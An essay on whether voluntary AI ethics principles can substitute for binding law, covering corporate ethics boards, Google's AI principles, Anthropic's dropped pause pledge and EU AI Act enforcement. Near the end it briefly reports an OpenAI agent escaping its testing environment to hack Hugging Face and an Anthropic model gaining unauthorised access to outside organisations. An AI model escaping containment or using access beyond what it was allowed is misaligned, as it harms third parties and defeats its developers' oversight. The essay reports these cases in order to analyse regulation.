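A company that pays for its own research can ignore both halves of Rességuier's model unless a law makes it comply. Hiring a well-meaning ethicist does not solve this problem if, as Bietti argues, the company decides how far the ethicist may question it. In the facial recognition example, an in-house ethicist could probably recommend collecting more photographs but would find it much harder to recommend giving up police contracts.

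Bietti's examples suggest that the limits are tight. According to Bietti, Apple barred its philosopher in residence, Joshua Cohen, from making public appearances, and Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions. Bietti also writes that Google fired the AI researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020 for sending colleagues a letter about her superiors' resistance to publishing a paper she had co-written. Gebru's ample normative capacity did not protect her job. She had helped to develop a method that Rességuier and Rodrigues recommend for documenting where a dataset came from and how people should use it.

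Google's employees had more success as a group. They petitioned in 2019, with 2,556 signatures, to remove one member of the company's new outside ethics council because of her record on LGBT rights. Google dissolved the whole council about a week after announcing it. The workers did constrain the company, but they did so by organising, and their campaign ended an ethics body.

Van Maanen concludes that critics of the industry should practise politics. He thinks that "What should I do?" is a poor question to begin with, because individuals seldom have the power to change an industry. Even if a critic persuaded Amazon to give up a device that harms the environment, Google or another company would take its place. He would start with four other questions:

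- Who does what to whom, and for whose benefit?
- When is the right moment to act?
- How do people justify the present arrangement, and how would a proposed action fit with those justifications?
- With whom should one work on these questions?

The first of these is close to what Rességuier and Rodrigues mean by attention to power. Van Maanen goes further and wants to replace the label "ethics" with "politics", partly because companies would find politics harder to use for public relations. The new label would probably help less than he hopes, since large technology companies are experienced lobbyists. His Amazon example is a better argument for law, although he does not use it that way. A statute that covers every manufacturer would stop a competitor from taking over the market.

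Van Maanen also contributed to *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a 2026 guest post by Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues on the philosophy site Daily Nous. It tells the stories of two ethicists. The leaders of a digital surveillance project invited "Sarah", an assistant professor of law whose story is based on a real case, to be its ethics adviser. She refused, explaining that the project conflicted with legal norms and was problematic for human rights. Months later she learned that the project had received its grant and that the application had named her as ethics adviser. She wrote to the funding agency but got no answer, and the project went ahead. "Adam", whose story is more loosely based on reality, is a doctoral student on a project with a technology company and government representatives. They promise to implement his recommendations, then dismiss or ignore them.

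Sarah's story raises a difficulty for Rességuier's later model. The agency could have withheld the money, and the application named an ethics adviser, but nobody acted on her objections. In a comment under the post, the philosopher Paula Boddington recalled taking a job as an ethicist on an EU-funded genomics project almost 20 years earlier and finding nothing to do. She wrote that the applicants had included the role to improve their chances of funding. These anecdotes show that a funder who requires an ethicist may get one with no influence, and that enforcement depends on somebody at the agency reading the letter, but they are too few to show how common such cases are.

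Herzog and colleagues want academics to agree on which collaborations to refuse, so that an ethicist who turns down a project knows that a colleague will not accept it instead. They admit that academics find it hard to police one another and that universities have little reason to disrupt their own income.

### How medical ethics gained legal backing in Britain

A profession can more easily keep its members to a shared position if it can expel them. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, offer British healthcare as a precedent. Ben Wagner had described ethics as an escape from regulation three years earlier.

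Doctors in Britain once had a great deal of freedom to set their own standards. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts what the doctor did, even if most would have acted differently. The legal scholars Charles Foster and José Miola complained that the law had abdicated its responsibility for ethical questions to the profession.

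The balance then shifted gradually. Courts stopped using the test to decide what doctors must tell patients about risks. The General Medical Council, which registers doctors, had long made little use of its power to regulate them. Until 1995 its guidance mainly listed the misconduct for which doctors could lose their registration, but since then it has also set out what good practice requires. In mental health, tribunals that must include lay members decide whether a patient's prolonged detention is justified. Delacroix and Wagner follow another legal scholar, Jonathan Montgomery, who argues that the law should protect doctors' freedom so that they can act on professional values, which lay people help to shape.

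This is the best reply to the charge that attention cannot bind anyone. A doctor still has to judge what a particular patient needs, but other people can examine that judgement and impose penalties. But the reply does not make ethics a substitute for law. Delacroix and Wagner write that strong professional bodies presuppose "robust top-down regulation". The two writers rely on other scholars' accounts of the legal changes and do not measure whether patients fared better.

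Van Maanen objects that Rességuier and Rodrigues present the relationship between ethics and regulation as too harmonious, when politics also involves conflict and refusal. Their own account of healthcare partly supports him, since they trace much of its legal regulation to a backlash against paternalistic doctors.

Delacroix and Wagner want professional bodies to develop AI standards with the public and to punish members who break them. They found that the two main computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, had not made clear what would happen to members who did. Licensing would give a professional body more power, but it is hard to introduce. In June 2019 Quebec's justice minister proposed extending engineers' licensing requirements to some computer systems. A coalition that included Microsoft and the Canadian company Element AI lobbied against the plan and proposed certifying only "critical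 software". Delacroix and Wagner also thought the plan was too broad, because it could have covered almost any computer system. They suggested starting with a few high-risk uses, such as data-intensive political campaigning, and slowly adding others.

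## What the record shows about voluntary principles and binding law

### Testing a code of ethics on developers

The ACM's code of ethics might influence developers who read it, even if the ACM does not punish members who break it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

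Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most adapted from questions that developers had posted online, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One dilemma was whether to copy company data onto a personal hard drive to work on it at home or stay late at work. Among professionals, 84% chose to stay late, both in the group that had seen the code (41 of 49) and in the group that had not (47 of 56). McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals.

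This result is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one developer's mind in ten. They also reminded the control group of ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one. And the participants only said what they would do in an imaginary job, with no boss or deadline. In other fields, several earlier experiments found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect.

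One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that cut emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. When the researchers asked afterwards about news stories participants had recognised, 19 students mentioned the scandal, and none of them would have written the software. If knowing about the scandal influenced their answers, this would support Rességuier and Rodrigues's view that ethics should start from particular situations. But the researchers did not decide who knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow such news may already have been more scrupulous.

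### Google's AI principles

A questionnaire can't show what a company does when a principle costs it money. Google has had to choose between the two several times. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and about a week later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google had already given in to its staff over Maven by then, and the principles turned that decision into a general promise.

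The promise may have had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may have given up nothing by withdrawing. In 2022, with the weapons pledge still in place, Google took a share of the replacement contract. This did not clearly break the pledge, since cloud computing is not a weapon.

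In February 2025 Google deleted its list of forbidden AI applications. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law. It was able to drop the pledge against forbidden applications, which had lasted almost seven years, without anyone's permission.

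Google set up an outside council that was supposed to help apply the principles, then dissolved it in 2019 after a petition by its employees. According to Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, the council's members were unpaid and would have met four times a year. The council could not veto projects, and Biddle and colleagues use it as an example of a merely symbolic ethics office. They also propose a way for outsiders to recognise such an office.

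Biddle and colleagues define ethics washing as advertising a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it. Unlike Metzinger's definition, theirs does not require a critic to prove that the company intended to avoid regulation. They judge an ethics office by whether it has power, in a sense they take from organisation theory. An office has power if it helps the company cope with uncertainty, if nobody else could easily do its work, and if other departments depend on it so much that closing it would quickly disrupt the main business. An investigator might ask whether the office can refuse a project, and whether it has ever done so. They also argue that a company that advertises its ethics owes people an answer to such questions. A refusal to answer is some evidence of ethics washing, but not proof.

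The last condition for power, that closing the office would hurt the company, is hard for an ethics office to meet. If its main work is to stop or delay projects, closing it would speed the company up, and would hurt only if others penalized the company for it. Biddle and colleagues say this pressure can come from the public and customers, from governments, or from people the company can't easily lose, such as major investors or scarce engineers. Their example of government pressure is the EU's AI Act, because a company that must comply with it needs people who know how. Law and ethics then support each other inside the company, as Rességuier and Rodrigues hoped. Even a powerful office can fail if it is too small for the company, if managers bypass it when a deadline is close, or if it helps cover up misconduct.

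Published documents give outsiders another check, though a rough one. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) describes how Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson compared what Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek published about their chatbots. Only Google and OpenAI mentioned responsible AI or something similar on their websites, and none of the four explained there how it affected the design of their chatbots. In the technical documents of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, responsible AI terms made up 0.004% of the words. A low count does not show that engineers ignored ethics, since they can describe a test for bias at length without using any of these terms. The lack of any explanation of how principles affected design is more telling, because the companies would want to advertise such an effect if there were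 one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The AI company Anthropic made a more demanding promise than Google's in 2023, when it said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe.

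The argument, which resembles Van Maanen's about Amazon, may be correct. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and people who relied on the promise at the time could reasonably have thought that the company had taken those competitors into account.

Google had also cited competition when it dropped its weapons pledge. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) describes a general pattern in which ethics reviewers inside companies keep their titles but lose influence as competition shortens the time for review and managers put release dates first. Its cases are Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, all chosen partly because of their public controversies over AI governance. These cases make the pattern plausible but don't show how often ethical oversight survives competition.

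If competition is the problem, the case for a law that binds every competitor holds even if no company acts in bad faith. This argument is stronger than the one from ethics washing because it also covers companies that sincerely want to keep a costly promise.

### Does talk about ethics displace regulation?

The claim that principles weaken regulation needs evidence about what legislators do. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of corporate influence on AI rules. It lists 27 patterns of influence, such as lobbying, political donations and officials taking jobs at companies they used to regulate, and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

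Birhane and colleagues include ethics washing among the 27 patterns and define it by behaviour, much as Biddle and colleagues do. They also recorded the arguments people used to justify corporate influence. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15%. The argument for self-regulation was among the less common.

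In this sample, opponents of regulation more often attacked it directly than offered ethics in its place. The timing of the articles may explain this. Birhane and colleagues took 75 of them from Reuters coverage around the final negotiations on the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The earliest of these date from October 2023. By then, most of the famous ethics guidelines from companies and governments were years old, and the EU was already negotiating a law. A company that wanted to delay regulation in 2018 could propose principles instead, but doing so was less useful once a bill existed.

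The other 25 articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled on regulation and corporate influence. The selection of articles matters a great deal, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles and 3% of those from Reuters. The patterns were also hard to identify. Two researchers who read each article separately chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any instance they could not agree on.

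News articles can show what companies said in public and what reporters noticed, but they miss most of what happens in private and can't show what the law would have contained if the companies had kept quiet. Birhane and colleagues write that their results do not establish causes. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, tried to learn more by interviewing 17 experts. Fifteen said industry influences policy through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems policymakers discuss. If principles displace law, this is roughly how they would do it. Legislators would spend their time on other problems, and reporters would have no bill to write about. But the interviews record experts' impressions that this happens and don't measure how much.

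### From the EU guidelines to the AI Act

In the EU, voluntary principles came before the law and influenced it. The preamble to the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lists the seven principles from the expert group's guidelines and describes them as non-binding. The Act's rules for high-risk systems turn several of them into legal duties for developers, such as checking training data for bias, keeping technical records, and designing the system so that a person can oversee it.

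The binding rules left out some of the principles. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an article that would have applied a version of the group's principles to all AI systems, but the final text did not include it. Environmental well-being, one of the seven, has no equivalent among the duties for high-risk systems. The Act mainly encourages companies to address it through codes of conduct, which are voluntary, as the guidelines were.

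Viljoen's objection was that a law can lack the necessary limits too, and the "red lines" that Metzinger and Bergmann drafted offer a way to check. The AI Act did better than the guidelines on three of the four subjects described earlier:

- It prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm to people.
- It prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing persons or preventing a terrorist attack.
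- It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- It does not cover autonomous weapons, because it does not apply to military uses.

Legislators restored limits that the expert group had removed. This counts against the strongest version of the ethics-washing charge, that voluntary guidelines permanently replace law. The guidelines may still have delayed the law. The prohibitions began to apply in February 2025, almost six years after the group published its final text, but nobody knows how long legislators would have taken without the guidelines.

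Limits can also disappear after a law has passed. The Act lets developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, use a code of practice to show that they comply. Industry helped draft the code, and Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that each draft was weaker than the last and that protections for human rights eventually became optional.

### Enforcing the AI Act in 2026

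The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until December 2027, therefore, the Act does not require a company that makes software for ranking job applicants to look for bias.

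The Commission had argued that companies could not comply without technical standards, which were late. Birhane and colleagues think the Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. Both may be right, since the lack of standards is a real obstacle and also a convenient reason for delay. The delay shows that a binding rule can be put off, much as Google could withdraw a pledge. Delaying the Act was harder, however, because the Commission had to publish a proposal and the Parliament and the member states had to agree to it. This took about eight months and gave opponents time to object. The Parliament and the member states also added a prohibition on AI apps that produce fake nude images of people without their consent.

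The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue. Two incidents that summer were the first test of these powers. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

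Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests sent to developers of the most advanced models cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Biddle and colleagues could say only that a company that advertises its ethics ought to answer questions about it, but under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't answer or gives a misleading answer.

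The requests had not led to a penalty by early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which it might open that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

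The Commission may also lack the authority to punish what happened. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters in October that it therefore does not cover the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

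The text of the Act supports arguments on both sides. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if nothing before release counted. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face is a real-world setting. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and neither company says it intended its model to break into anything. I think the argument from "development" is the better one for the Commission, although it is easier to make about a model that the company has since released than about one it never released.

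The research ethics review that Rességuier and Ufert proposed would not close this gap, because it does not bind companies that fund their own research. The pause that Anthropic gave up in February would also have applied during training, when the Act's authority is least certain.
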